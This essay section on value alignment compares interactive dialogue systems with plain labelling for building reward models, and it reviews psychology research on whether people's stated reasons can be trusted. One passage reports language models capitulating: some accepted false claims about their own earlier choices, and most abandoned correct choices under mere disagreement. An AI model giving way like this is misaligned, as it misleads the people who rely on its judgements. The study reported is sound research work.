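Blair and colleagues also appeal to research on consumers and doctors. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier and longer account of their system, cites a 2014 paper by Hauser, Dong and Ding, which found that prompts to reflect and realistic decisions both helped consumers report their preferences more accurately. The benefit of realistic decisions supports well-designed labelling as much as dialogue, because a person can make a realistic decision without discussing it.

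The cited medical studies found that doctors diagnosed patients more accurately when prompted to reflect. A diagnosis is right or wrong whatever the doctor thinks, and researchers can check a shopper's stated preferences against what she later buys. They have no comparable way to check a judgement about how much two years of waiting should count. Both lines of research therefore make it more plausible that reflection helps people think and report carefully, but neither can show that it leads to better moral judgements.

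### How Blair and colleagues' system works

Blair and colleagues call their system Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA). In the study about respect, participants watched short clips of a simulated farm, a six-by-six grid divided into four orchards, each belonging to a different agent. Participants judged the blue agent, which earned points for picking apples and nothing for collecting garbage.

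The system first has to choose a few clips that differ from one another. It starts with a pool of more than 1,000 and turns each into a list of numbers, which record where the agents, apples and garbage are at every step. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the clips into *k* clusters. It looks for the grouping that minimises

Σᵢ Σ ‖φ(τ) − μᵢ‖²

where φ(τ) is the list of numbers for clip τ, μᵢ is the average of cluster *i*, and the inner sum covers the clips in that cluster. In other words, it keeps each clip as close as possible to the average of its group. The user sees the clip nearest to each average. This gives a good spread of movements around the grid, though not necessarily a good spread of the things the user cares about.

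For each clip, the system prompts the user to say whether the agent acted respectfully and to explain why in one to three sentences. The system stores the answer with a text version of the clip, in which letters mark the position of each agent, apple and piece of garbage.

A language model then reads all the answers, guesses which features the user is relying on, and suggests others to consider. In the 2024 paper's example, it guesses that the user cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests considering whether the agent collects garbage or steals apples. The user says whether the guess is right and whether the other features matter.

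Blair and colleagues give three reasons for this step. Features help the reward model generalise to new clips, the suggestions encourage reflection, and they can raise something important that none of the chosen clips showed.

Users whose views have changed can explain the same clips again. In the full procedure, they repeat this until they say their views have settled. To save time, the studies allowed only one repeat, and seven of the 21 participants in the study of respect took it.

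Next, the system asks the user about the clip in a separate pool with the highest uncertainty, *U* = 1 − |*p*(respectful) − *p*(disrespectful)|. It adds the user's answer and explanation to the conversation. The full procedure repeats this step until *U* is below a chosen threshold for every clip, although the studies again limited it to one round.

The whole conversation then becomes the context for the verbal reward model, which gives a new clip a reward of 1 if the clip counts as respectful and 0 if not. The farm study's models used only four explained clips per person, and the driving study's used six.

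Participants' explanations of respect involved 12 different features. One person cared only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three people used seven features each. Some features depended on the order of events, such as whether the agent collected garbage before picking apples. Some participants thought entering a neighbour's orchard was acceptable if the neighbour had done it first. Only one pair of participants used the same set of features. This variety may be the best practical argument for the system, because a designer who had to list the relevant features in advance would probably have missed some.

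### An invented exchange about respect

To see how the steps fit together, imagine a user called Priya. Her answers and all the probabilities below are invented.

The system shows Priya three clips. In the first, the agent picks apples in its own orchard, and she calls this respectful because "it kept to its own trees". In the second, it takes two apples from a neighbour, which she calls disrespectful. In the third, it wanders through a neighbour's orchard and takes nothing. She calls this disrespectful too, because "it had no business being there".

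The language model guesses that Priya is judging whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It asks whether she would also consider stealing apples or collecting garbage. Priya replies that stealing is worse than trespassing. She hadn't thought about garbage, but decides it would be fine to go next door to clear up a neighbour's. She doesn't need to change her verdict on the third clip, because that agent didn't clear anything up.

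The system now applies what it has learned to three new clips:

| What the agent does | *p*(respectful) | *p*(disrespectful) | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks apples at home | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Clears a neighbour's garbage and leaves | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Clears a neighbour's garbage, then takes an apple | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

For the last clip, *U* is 1 − |0.55 − 0.45| = 0.90, so the system asks Priya about it. She says it is disrespectful because "tidying up doesn't entitle it to an apple". With her answer added, the model gives that clip probabilities of 0.08 and 0.92, and *U* falls to 0.16. The probabilities for the agent that cleared up and left also change, to 0.88 and 0.12, so *U* for that clip is 0.24. If the threshold is 0.3, the system then stops asking questions.

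Priya has now judged four clips, one respectful and three disrespectful. Her labels alone would fit the rule "never leave your own orchard", and a reward model that learned this rule would penalise the agent for clearing up in a neighbouring orchard. The conversation ruled out that rule. One more label could have done the same, but only if someone had known to ask about an agent that enters another orchard to help.

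The example also shows why the suggestions matter. If the language model had never mentioned garbage, it might have given the helpful trespasser probabilities of 0.03 and 0.97, with a *U* of only 0.06. The system would have been confidently wrong, and the low *U* would have given no reason to ask, because *U* measures how unsure the reward model is about Priya's verdict, not how likely the model is to be mistaken.

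The final yes-or-no reward leaves out some of what Priya said. She thinks stealing is worse than trespassing, but both get a reward of 0, so training would give the agent no reason to prefer one to the other. Developers could fix this with a graded score, since dialogue doesn't require a yes-or-no reward.

### Three ways to ask a question

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* takes a simpler approach, called generative active task elicitation (GATE). A language model reads a description of the task and the conversation so far, then writes the next question. Afterwards, a language model reads the transcript and predicts the person's verdicts on new cases. IRDA calculates which question to ask, whereas in GATE the researchers just instruct the model to make each question informative and easy to answer.

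"Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models" compares GATE with other methods by whether the questions adapt to earlier answers and whether people can answer freely or only label examples. Active learning adapts its questions but only collects labels, while a written prompt lets people write freely but doesn't adapt to what they write. GATE is meant to adapt its questions and allow free answers.

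The researchers tried three types of question. One of their topics was when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. The table paraphrases questions and answers from their transcripts.

| Question type | Example | Participant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Generated case | Is it ethical to steal from a large corporation that would hardly notice, to feed a family that can't afford food? | Probably fine to feed the family, but not to get back at the corporation |
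| Yes or no | Is it ethical if you could afford the bread but the shop is closed? | No, because breaking in damages the shop |
| Open | How do circumstances such as extreme hunger affect the ethics of stealing bread? | Stealing is wrong, but stealing to survive isn't immoral |

Judging a generated case is a labelling task. It differs from ordinary active learning mainly in that a language model writes the case instead of picking it from a fixed pool, so the case can describe a situation that the designers never collected. People can also type whatever they like in response. The participant in the first row gave a reason and added their own case about revenge, whereas answering only "yes" would have given a plain label.

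Yes-or-no questions can cover general policies as well as single cases. For instance, an interviewer could ask whether a patient's social status should ever affect who gets a kidney. The answer could reveal a conflict between someone's principles and their choices, as the sliders did in the Moral Machine dispute. These questions are quick to answer, and they worked better than people's own written instructions in all three of the researchers' tasks, though the result on the moral task was inconclusive. But people can respond only to principles that the language model's questions cover.

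Open questions can bring out concerns that nobody anticipated, but the researchers warn that these questions may be too broad or too hard to answer. For example, the answer in the table, "Stealing to survive isn't immoral", covers a starving person but leaves it unclear whether someone may steal because they will be hungry next week. Asking about a specific case would help to settle that.

The difference between labelling and dialogue is therefore one of degree. IRDA begins and ends with verdicts on particular clips, and GATE can consist entirely of asking people to judge cases. The methods differ in how much people can say beyond a verdict and in how much the reward model relies on what they add. Priya's remark about garbage determined how her reward model treated clips she had never seen. This is a great advantage if the remark reflects how she would judge those clips, but a serious problem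 if it only sounded reasonable when the system asked.

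## The case for distrusting stated reasons

Sceptics about dialogue doubt that people know why they judge as they do. Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which researchers controlled what influenced people's choices, or secretly changed people's answers and then asked them to explain the altered versions.

### Explanations worked out afterwards

The sceptics' classic source is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study it reports, 52 passersby in a shop examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

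Nisbett and Wilson think that people usually answer "why?" by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice, and rarely by looking back at what went on in their minds. The knit of a stocking is a plausible reason for liking it, unlike its place on the table. On this account, people's reasons are sometimes correct, but only when the real cause is also a plausible one.

Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested this by having women read a long job application from a would-be counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants judged the applicant's intelligence, sympathy and flexibility and how much they liked her, then said how each detail had affected each judgement. The researchers worked out the true effects by comparing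 the judgements of participants who had read different versions. They also asked outsiders, who never saw the application, to guess how such details would affect their own judgements.

| Judgement | Correlation between participants' reports and the true effects | Correlation between participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
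| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants accurately reported what had shaped their view of the applicant's intelligence, probably because most people share clear ideas about what makes someone seem intelligent. For the other three judgements, their reports were almost useless as a guide to what had influenced them. The outsiders gave much the same answers throughout, so participants seem to have relied on common beliefs about people rather than private knowledge of their own minds.

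If people share a mistaken theory about their own judgements, collecting more transcripts won't fix the problem, because every transcript will contain the same systematic error.

People can even get cause and effect backwards. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students watched an interview with a teacher with a European accent, who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most of those who saw the warm version found his accent attractive, while most of those who saw the cold version found it irritating. Students who saw the cold version denied that disliking the teacher had affected their view of his accent, and said that the accent had made them dislike him. A reward model trained on their stated reasons would learn to penalise the accent, when the real problem was the teacher's coldness.

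Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge the weaknesses of these studies. They chose many of the situations because they expected people to be wrong about them. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The hidden influence may also have been just enough to change the outcome, in which case people could have been right that something else mattered more.

The stockings study also shows a weakness of labels, since they would have favoured whichever pair was on the right. Researchers can average out this bias by shuffling the positions, but they have no equally simple way to correct stated reasons that rest on a mistaken theory most people share.

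### Moral reasons and moral dumbfounding

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, applied a similar idea to morality. In his social intuitionist model, moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, which are feelings of approval or disapproval that appear without conscious reasoning. People reason later, when someone asks for a justification, and they do so more like a lawyer building a case than a judge looking for the truth.

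The best-known evidence for distrusting stated reasons is moral dumbfounding, in which people stick to a moral judgement after running out of reasons for it. In the standard example, an adult brother and sister on holiday decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say this was wrong and mention inbreeding or emotional damage, though the story rules out both. Many end up saying they can't explain why it's wrong but just know it is. When an interviewer in the original experiment argued against each reason participants gave, the share who thought the siblings' behaviour was acceptable rose only from 20% to 32%.

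Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that most of these people had good reasons all along. Their participants tended to doubt the story's claim that the siblings would come to no harm. An interviewer who keeps insisting that nobody was hurt makes it awkward to repeat this doubt, so people drop it and seem to have no reasons left. Others may think incest is wrong even when it is harmless, which is also a reason, though not one the interviewer would accept. Participants showed all the usual signs of dumbfounding but later took back their admission that they had no reasons. After allowing for people's beliefs about harm and their moral standards, the researchers estimated the true rate of dumbfounding at about zero.

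The criticism is convincing, and it points to a risk in designing dialogue systems. If an interviewer keeps telling Maria that her reason doesn't apply, she may stop defending it while still believing it. The transcript would then misrepresent her because of how she was interviewed, not because she lacked insight.

Dumbfounding may also have little to do with cases like kidney allocation. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* explains that the original experiment included a story about whether to steal a drug to save a loved one's life. The researchers expected participants to weigh the pros and cons of that story calmly, and predicted dumbfounding only for things like incest and cannibalism. Choosing between two patients is much more like the drug story.

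There is other evidence that people reason towards conclusions they already favour, but the review *Moral judgment as information processing* notes that most of it concerns people's judgements about themselves, such as how clever or healthy they are. People usually have less at stake when they judge strangers, although according to the review, moral views can bias later reasoning even then.

Haidt's own model also leaves room for dialogue. Haidt argues that people rarely reason their way out of an intuition on their own, but that they can change their minds when other people prompt new intuitions or when they imagine someone else's position. An interviewer who asks Maria to picture nine years on dialysis might therefore change her judgement, even if the reasons she gives afterwards are rationalisations. Haidt adds that the model describes how people judge, not how they should, and that following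 intuitions can have disastrous results in public policy. The model therefore gives a reason to doubt people's explanations, but it doesn't justify treating their quick labels as wise.

### Defending an answer one never gave

It is usually hard to prove that a reason came after the judgement, because nobody can observe what caused the judgement. Choice-blindness experiments get around this by having people explain a choice they didn't make. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first such experiment, in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and some justified their choice with features that only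 the rejected face had.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. In a park, 160 people rated their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. One statement was that governments ought to be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned the page, a lightly glued slip came away, revealing a version with "permitted" in place of "forbidden". The rating stayed the same, so someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now appeared to support it. The experimenters then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

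Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, either on the spot or when the experimenters later asked whether anything had seemed odd, but 69% of participants accepted at least one. Three independent raters read the explanations without knowing the original answers and agreed that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once.

Not all of these people were indifferent, since the reversals they missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People with more extreme ratings noticed more often, but they still missed 31% of reversals when the original answer was at either end of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

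The result is also a problem for Haidt's view. Hall and colleagues point out that if strong gut feelings drive moral judgement, the reversed statements should have felt wrong. They suggest that argument may play a larger part in moral judgement than intuitionists allow. They also resist the conclusion that opinions people fail to defend aren't real, since that would mean about half of their participants had no real opinion on the most prominent issues in Swedish public debate.

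### Swapped choices in AI feedback

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for choice blindness in the kind of labelling that developers use to train language models. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses and picked the better one. After half of these choices, a new page showed the selected response on its own and asked the participant to justify the choice. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the rejected response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

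Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. In one trial, a participant had chosen a response that connected Lucifer's name "morning star" with the planet Venus. The swapped response said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it for giving specific and accurate information.

However, most justifications weren't like this. Language models sorted them by what they referred to, and Wu reports that all the classifications were then checked by hand.

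| What the justification referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| Something in the response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Something in the swapped response | 21% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

In about a fifth of cases, participants clearly invented reasons for the response they had rejected. More often, they gave a reason that fitted their original choice and didn't mention that the page showed a different response.

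The 91% may also overstate how little people noticed. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that this wasn't the response they had selected, so someone who noticed but said nothing counted as having missed it. Across the task and a questionnaire at the end, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine of them described the trick afterwards but had never objected to it. Wu replies that the distinction makes no difference to developers, who can't correct a mistake that nobody reports.

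The experiment shows that justifying a label doesn't verify it. Suppose a software bug recorded Maria's choices the wrong way round. If her developers showed her each recorded choice and asked her to defend it, Wu's results suggest that she would object to fewer than one in ten. Wu mentions a real bug of this sort in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, where corrected ratings favoured a different response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only months after release, when they inspected the data by hand.

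A careful reader could learn more from the justifications than from participants' objections alone. Of the 129 justifications that referred to anything specific, 87 pointed to the original choice or to the swap, and 42 pointed to the wrong response. This provides some evidence about any single label, though it is weak.

The experiment doesn't show that people's first choices were wrong. Wu made each swap after the participant had chosen, so the original label wasn't affected. But many of those labels may have reflected only slight preferences. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Someone who barely prefers one unfamiliar text to another has little reason to remember which one they chose. The same person may defend a choice about a dying patient more firmly.

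Replacing people with language models wouldn't remove the problem. Wu gave 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, the same kind of comparison and then calmly but falsely told them that they had preferred the other response. Nine almost always corrected the claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. Some models seemed to be checking their earlier text. When Wu first had them give only a choice, without reasons they could refer back to, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The models gave in more often to disagreement than to a false statement about their choice. When Wu described their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider it, 13 models gave in at a median rate of 91%.

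### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Nobody secretly swaps choices in ordinary labelling, so the 91% isn't an estimate of how many labels are wrong. To measure the damage wrong labels would do, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from the same dataset, after reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels at random. One model had 86 million parameters and the other 2 billion, both small by current standards.

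Wu tested the models on comparisons they hadn't seen, measuring pairwise accuracy (how often a model gives the preferred response the higher score) and reward margin (the average gap between the two scores). Reversing 16% of the labels halved the margin for the smaller model, and reversing 33% halved it for the larger one. Accuracy fell only slightly, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%. It dropped to the level of guessing only when half of the labels were reversed.

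The Bradley-Terry formula explains much of this difference. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 2.2. If 16% of the labels are reversed at random, A will win in only

0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.10 = 0.772

of the recorded comparisons. The fitted gap is then ln(0.772 / 0.228), or about 1.2. The margin has nearly halved, but A still scores higher, so the model's accuracy on this pair is unchanged. A smaller margin isn't harmful in itself if the ranking survives.

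Label errors can change the preferences a model learns. When Wu reversed 30% of labels at random, the smaller model's preference differed from that of a model trained on clean labels in 20% of test pairs. When Wu instead reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs that were closest, the figure rose to 40%. The second result is more worrying because people are probably most likely to mislabel a pair, or forget their choice, when the two options seem nearly equal. If so, testing with random errors would understate the damage.

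Wu also tested whether the reward models could still pick good responses. A language model wrote 64 candidates for each of 200 prompts, and the model trained on clean labels graded the candidate that each reward model scored highest. The benefit of selecting responses this way shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, and it disappeared when half were wrong. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising as the number of candidates increased, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

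These results are a problem for labelling as much as for dialogue. They suggest developers shouldn't rely on accuracy alone to find bad labels, and the swap experiment suggests they can't rely on people's justifications either.

### When giving reasons changes the judgement

Asking people for reasons might make their judgements worse, as well as producing unreliable explanations. Haidt warns that searching for reasons can temporarily change people's attitudes, so standard moral interviews may fail to measure what people really believe.

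Haidt's evidence includes a 1991 paper by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler. In its best-known experiment, students tasted strawberry jams, and those who had to analyse why they liked or disliked each one gave ratings that agreed less with expert tasters' ratings. Two years later, Wilson and other colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. Students who had first analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters some weeks afterwards. The usual explanation is that people focus on whatever is easiest to put into words, then adjust their preference to match.

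The same thing could happen when people choose between kidney patients. "More years of life" is easy to say and defend, so a participant who has to explain each choice may give it more weight than she otherwise would. But jam and posters are matters of taste, where a person's immediate reaction matters a lot. A judgement about patients also has to be fair to people who aren't there, and there is no special reason to trust a first reaction about that.

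People's reasons for a choice they never made can also change their later choices. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note that people in such experiments later liked the option swapped in for their own choice more. Wu cites similar work in which reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

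### Where people do know their reasons

The best evidence against the sceptics comes from policy capturing, a method in which a researcher fits a model to many of a person's choices and compares its weights with the weights the person says they use. Early studies often found a poor match. But Reilly and Doherty reported in 1989 that people could often recognise their own fitted weights among other people's, so they may have known more than they could easily state.

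*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) criticises the older research for assuming that everyone chooses by adding up weighted features. In its data, only 40% of people did so. The rest seemed to use shortcuts, such as choosing based on a single feature or counting how many features favoured each option. If researchers fit a model that assumes the wrong method, an accurate self-report will look mistaken.

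Morris and colleagues had participants make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine features in a table. Participants then rated how much they had cared about each feature. The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices and compared the weights from the best-fitting models with the ratings. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. Relying on a single feature is easy to report, but leaving out the people who did so lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

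Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett and Bellows's comparison with outsiders, but this time each outsider saw all of a participant's choices and earned a bonus for working out the weights correctly. The outsiders still did worse than the participants, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So participants knew something about their own choices that a well-informed observer couldn't infer. Morris and colleagues think this was probably introspection, although they can't rule out that people relied on other knowledge about themselves.

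Few decision scientists expected this result. When the researchers described the study of homes to 147 of them, their average prediction for the correlation was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

Participants were worse at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected by chance. A person may therefore be right that waiting time matters a lot to her but wrong about whether she treats it as a threshold or a sliding scale.

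These findings are more compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's than they first appear. Morris and colleagues asked about features plainly shown in a table, whereas nobody thought to look for the influence of an item's position on a shop table. People seem to know fairly well how much they care about the things they consciously compare, but much less about background influences. Kidney profiles list waiting time and dependants, so reports about those features may be quite accurate. Reports about whether a patient's social status or drinking history affected the choice deserve more suspicion. Morris and colleagues warn that people may not know about their social biases, or may not want to admit them.

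The task also favoured accuracy in some ways. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and participants had 100 choices to learn from. In the interviews about kidney patients, people made only three choices and then struggled to put numbers on their weights. A rating scale after a long series of choices might have worked better than an open question. None of Morris and colleagues' studies involved a moral decision, so the correlations of 0.8 may not carry over to moral decisions.

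### Testing a reason on new cases

Defenders of dialogue can accept much of the sceptics' evidence and still find stated reasons useful. A reward model has to predict how Maria would judge new cases, and her stated reason can help it do so even if that reason didn't cause her first judgement. Perhaps she picked a patient on a whim and only then decided that long waits should count. If she goes on to give weight to long waits when judging other patients, her reason is still useful for predicting those judgements.

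In choice-blindness experiments, people explain a choice after making it, when they have something to defend. Before Maria sees any patients, an interviewer could instead ask her what should matter, which prevents her from tailoring her criteria to a particular patient. Wu similarly recommends that people state their criteria before committing to a choice. Asking first doesn't guarantee insight, because in several of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, people who predicted their reactions in advance made the same mistakes as people who explained them afterwards.

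A conversation can also check a reason against further choices, which the swap experiments didn't do. Suppose Maria has chosen patient B over patient A for a transplant, and says she did so because B had waited longer. B, unlike A, would also be able to work full-time afterwards. A sceptic suspects that Maria really favours people who can work, and cites waiting time because it sounds more respectable.

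To find out, the interviewer prepares eight new pairs in which the patient who has waited longer would work less and everything else is equal. Maria should usually pick the patient who has waited longer if her explanation is right, and the other patient if the sceptic is right. Nobody is perfectly consistent, so we assume that the correct explanation predicts each choice with 80% accuracy.

Suppose she picks the longer-waiting patient in six of the eight pairs. The relative support for the two explanations is

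(0.8⁶ × 0.2²) / (0.2⁶ × 0.8²) = 4⁴ = 256.

Her answers are 256 times more probable if waiting time drives her choices than if work drives them. If she had picked the longer-waiting patient only four times, the ratio would be 1, and neither explanation would predict her choices well.

The sceptic has one good objection left. After telling the interviewer that waiting matters, Maria may simply be trying to live up to what she said. The interviewer can mix the test pairs with unrelated ones and avoid mentioning her reason, but a better safeguard is to have some of the pairs judged before she gives any reasons. If her original labels included four such pairs and she judged the other four after the conversation, the results might look like one of these:

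| Longer-waiting patient chosen before | Chosen after | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | Her reason described a preference she already had |
| 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Giving the reason, or the conversation around it, changed her choices |
| 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | Her reason doesn't describe how she chooses |

A real test would need more pairs, since people can easily get three or four out of four by chance. It would also need a reason specific enough for the results to contradict it. If Maria had said only that B "seemed more deserving", any of these results would fit, and more than a third of the justifications in Wu's experiment were at least that vague.

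In the first case, developers can use Maria's reason with some confidence. In the second, her reason may predict her future judgements well, but developers would have to decide whether her earlier or later choices better represent her values. In the third, a reward model built on her reason would be wrong about these patients. The interviewer could show her the conflict and ask whether she wants to change her choices or give up the reason.

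## Short dialogues and labels compared directly

If people's reasons are useful for training, a reward model given those reasons should predict their judgements of new cases better than one that isn't. Blair and colleagues tested this in both studies of their dialogue system, IRDA, and also compared IRDA with neural networks trained only on labels.

### What reflection added to explained examples

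The researchers recruited 21 people from the University of Waterloo for the study about respect. Each participant talked to the system about the simulated farm, then labelled the same 50 clips. The researchers used 30 of these clips to train the networks and kept the other 20 for testing.

They scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the clips a person called respectful and on the clips that person called disrespectful. This stops a model from doing well just by repeating the more common verdict. If someone calls 16 of 20 clips disrespectful, a model that always predicts "disrespectful" is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 100% and 0%.

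Reward models given the whole dialogue averaged 68%, compared with 59% for models given a version without the reflection. The nine-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 13 points (p = .002). Guessing would score 50%, so including the reflection doubled the models' margin over guessing, though 68% is still a modest score.

In the driving study, nine people decided whether a car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve. Here the researchers used plain accuracy, which was 65% with reflection and 53% without it. The 12-point gap is equivalent to two or three more correct predictions out of 20 for each person. It is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 4 to 27 and a p-value of .05. The interval extends much further above 12 than below it, which suggests that a few people with large gains account for much of the average gain.

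Blair and colleagues adapted the version without reflection from a 2022 system by Kwon and colleagues, in which users pick examples of the behaviour they want and explain them. This version went beyond labelling because it kept participants' explanations of the clips, but it left out the system's guesses about which features mattered, its suggestions and people's replies. The gains of nine and 12 points therefore measure what those exchanges added to a set of explained examples.

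They may also include the benefit of an extra example. The 2025 paper implies that both versions used the same explained cases, including the last one, which the system chose as the most uncertain. In their longer 2024 account, Blair and colleagues say the simpler version used only what people wrote before reflecting, which would exclude that case. With only four explained clips per person on the farm, one well-chosen clip could make a noticeable difference.

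### Thirty labels against one dialogue

The comparison with labels used small neural networks, some trained on one person's 30 labels and others on everyone's labels together. In the driving study, the networks took either a list of numbers describing each dilemma or a picture of it.

| Reward model | Respect on the farm (balanced accuracy) | Driving dilemmas (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
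| Explained examples without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% from numbers, 67% from pictures |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% from numbers, 77% from pictures |

The dialogue scored nine points higher than 30 labels on the farm, but 14 points lower in the driving study when the network had the list of numbers. According to a figure caption in the 2024 account, IRDA "consistently outperforms other approaches" in the driving study. With 30 labels per person, however, all four kinds of network scored higher than IRDA, so the caption can only be true of networks trained on fewer labels.

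Labelling was also faster. The first two rows below give the average times Blair and colleagues reported, and the other two are calculated from those times.

| | Farm | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 15 min 57 s | 18 min 28 s |
| 50 labels | 13 min 37 s | 11 min 51 s |
| 30 labels at the same pace | about 8 min | about 7 min |
| Labels that would fit into the dialogue's time | about 59 | about 78 |

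In the driving study, labels gave better predictions in less than half the time. In the farm study, the dialogue led by nine points but took each person about eight minutes longer. A fair test would have given both methods the same time, which would have meant 59 labels per person. Nobody gave that many, so we don't know whether the networks trained on farm labels would have matched the dialogue. Labelling may also have been slightly faster than usual, because participants had already spent a quarter of an hour thinking about similar cases.

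### Why labels won on driving but not on the farm

Blair and colleagues attribute the different results partly to how much people agreed with one another. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.34 for respect and 0.46 for driving. Participants also used more of the same features when judging driving dilemmas. For example, eight of the nine wanted to minimise casualties, and eight considered whether pedestrians were obeying traffic rules.

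The pooled networks' results depended on how much people agreed with each other. In the farm study, a network trained on 630 labels from 21 people did no better than guessing, because labels that were right for one person were wrong for another. In the driving study, where people agreed more, 270 labels from nine people were enough to train a network to 77% accuracy.

But agreement between people can't directly explain why the individual networks did so much better on driving, because each network learned from only one person's labels. The input is a more likely explanation.

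For the driving dilemmas, the researchers described each choice with 26 numbers. These included how many more people would die if the car swerved, whether the pedestrians had a green signal, and how many characters of each type were on either side. Someone had already picked out the features likely to matter, including the two that participants mentioned most, so the network only had to learn how much weight to give each one.

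The farm network received only the position of everything on the grid at each step, or 3,240 numbers for a 30-step clip. It had to learn from 30 labels that some patterns in these numbers meant "entered a neighbour's orchard" and that this mattered. It had more than 100,000 adjustable weights, compared with fewer than 1,000 for the driving network.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from a test in which the networks received images of the driving dilemmas instead of ready-made features. The individual networks' accuracy fell from 79% to 67%, about the same as the dialogue's 65%. The people and their labels were the same, so most of labelling's advantage came from having the right features supplied in advance.

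The farm comparison also put labels at a disadvantage. The language model read a text version of each clip, which described the agent's moves and stated whether the agent was in its own orchard. The network had to infer this from coordinates, and staying in its own orchard was the feature that participants used most often.

Dialogue should therefore help most when nobody knows in advance which features matter, and labels may be enough when designers have already listed them. Kidney allocation looks more like the driving study, since a patient profile contains only a few features and simple models already predicted about 90% of the choices that Boerstler and colleagues collected. To help there, dialogue would have to add something the profile leaves out.

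Some judgements may also be hard to capture in conversation. One participant in the driving study reported deciding three or four especially difficult cases by "first instinct" or "vibes". A label records such a judgement as well as any other, but a conversation beforehand can't bring out a reason the person doesn't have. This probably accounts for only a small part of the gap, because most participants felt able to explain how they decided.

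Neither study compared the language model's predictions after reading a person's dialogue with the same model's predictions after seeing only that person's verdicts on the same clips. This comparison is important because it would have isolated the value of what people said. The two methods also differed in the kind of model that learned from them and in how the researchers described the cases to that model.

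### Judgements made after the conversation

Because the test labels came after the dialogue, they may have favoured the models that were given it. If Priya, the invented farm user, started to think about garbage only because the system mentioned it, she may then look out for it in the test clips. A reward model given the conversation can predict this, while one given only her earlier explanations can't. Some of the benefit of reflection could therefore come from the conversation leading people towards the features it mentioned.

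This would matter most for people who changed their minds. Neither version of the paper reports how many did. However, a smaller share of people re-explained their examples in the driving study, and the benefit of reflection was no smaller there. Changes of mind therefore probably aren't the whole explanation, though nine people provide only weak evidence.

The order of events may have helped labelling as well. People gave the networks' training and test labels in the same sitting, after the same conversation. If the dialogue made people more consistent, the networks benefited too, and people who label without dialogue might produce worse training data. Researchers could avoid both problems by randomly assigning each person to one method and testing everyone on cases they judge some days later.

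The language models were old as well. According to the 2025 paper, the system used GPT-3.5, while the 2024 account lists GPT-4 Turbo for guessing which features a person is using. A current model would probably make better use of the same transcript, but it might also make better use of explained examples or bare labels, so the gaps between the methods could shrink or grow.

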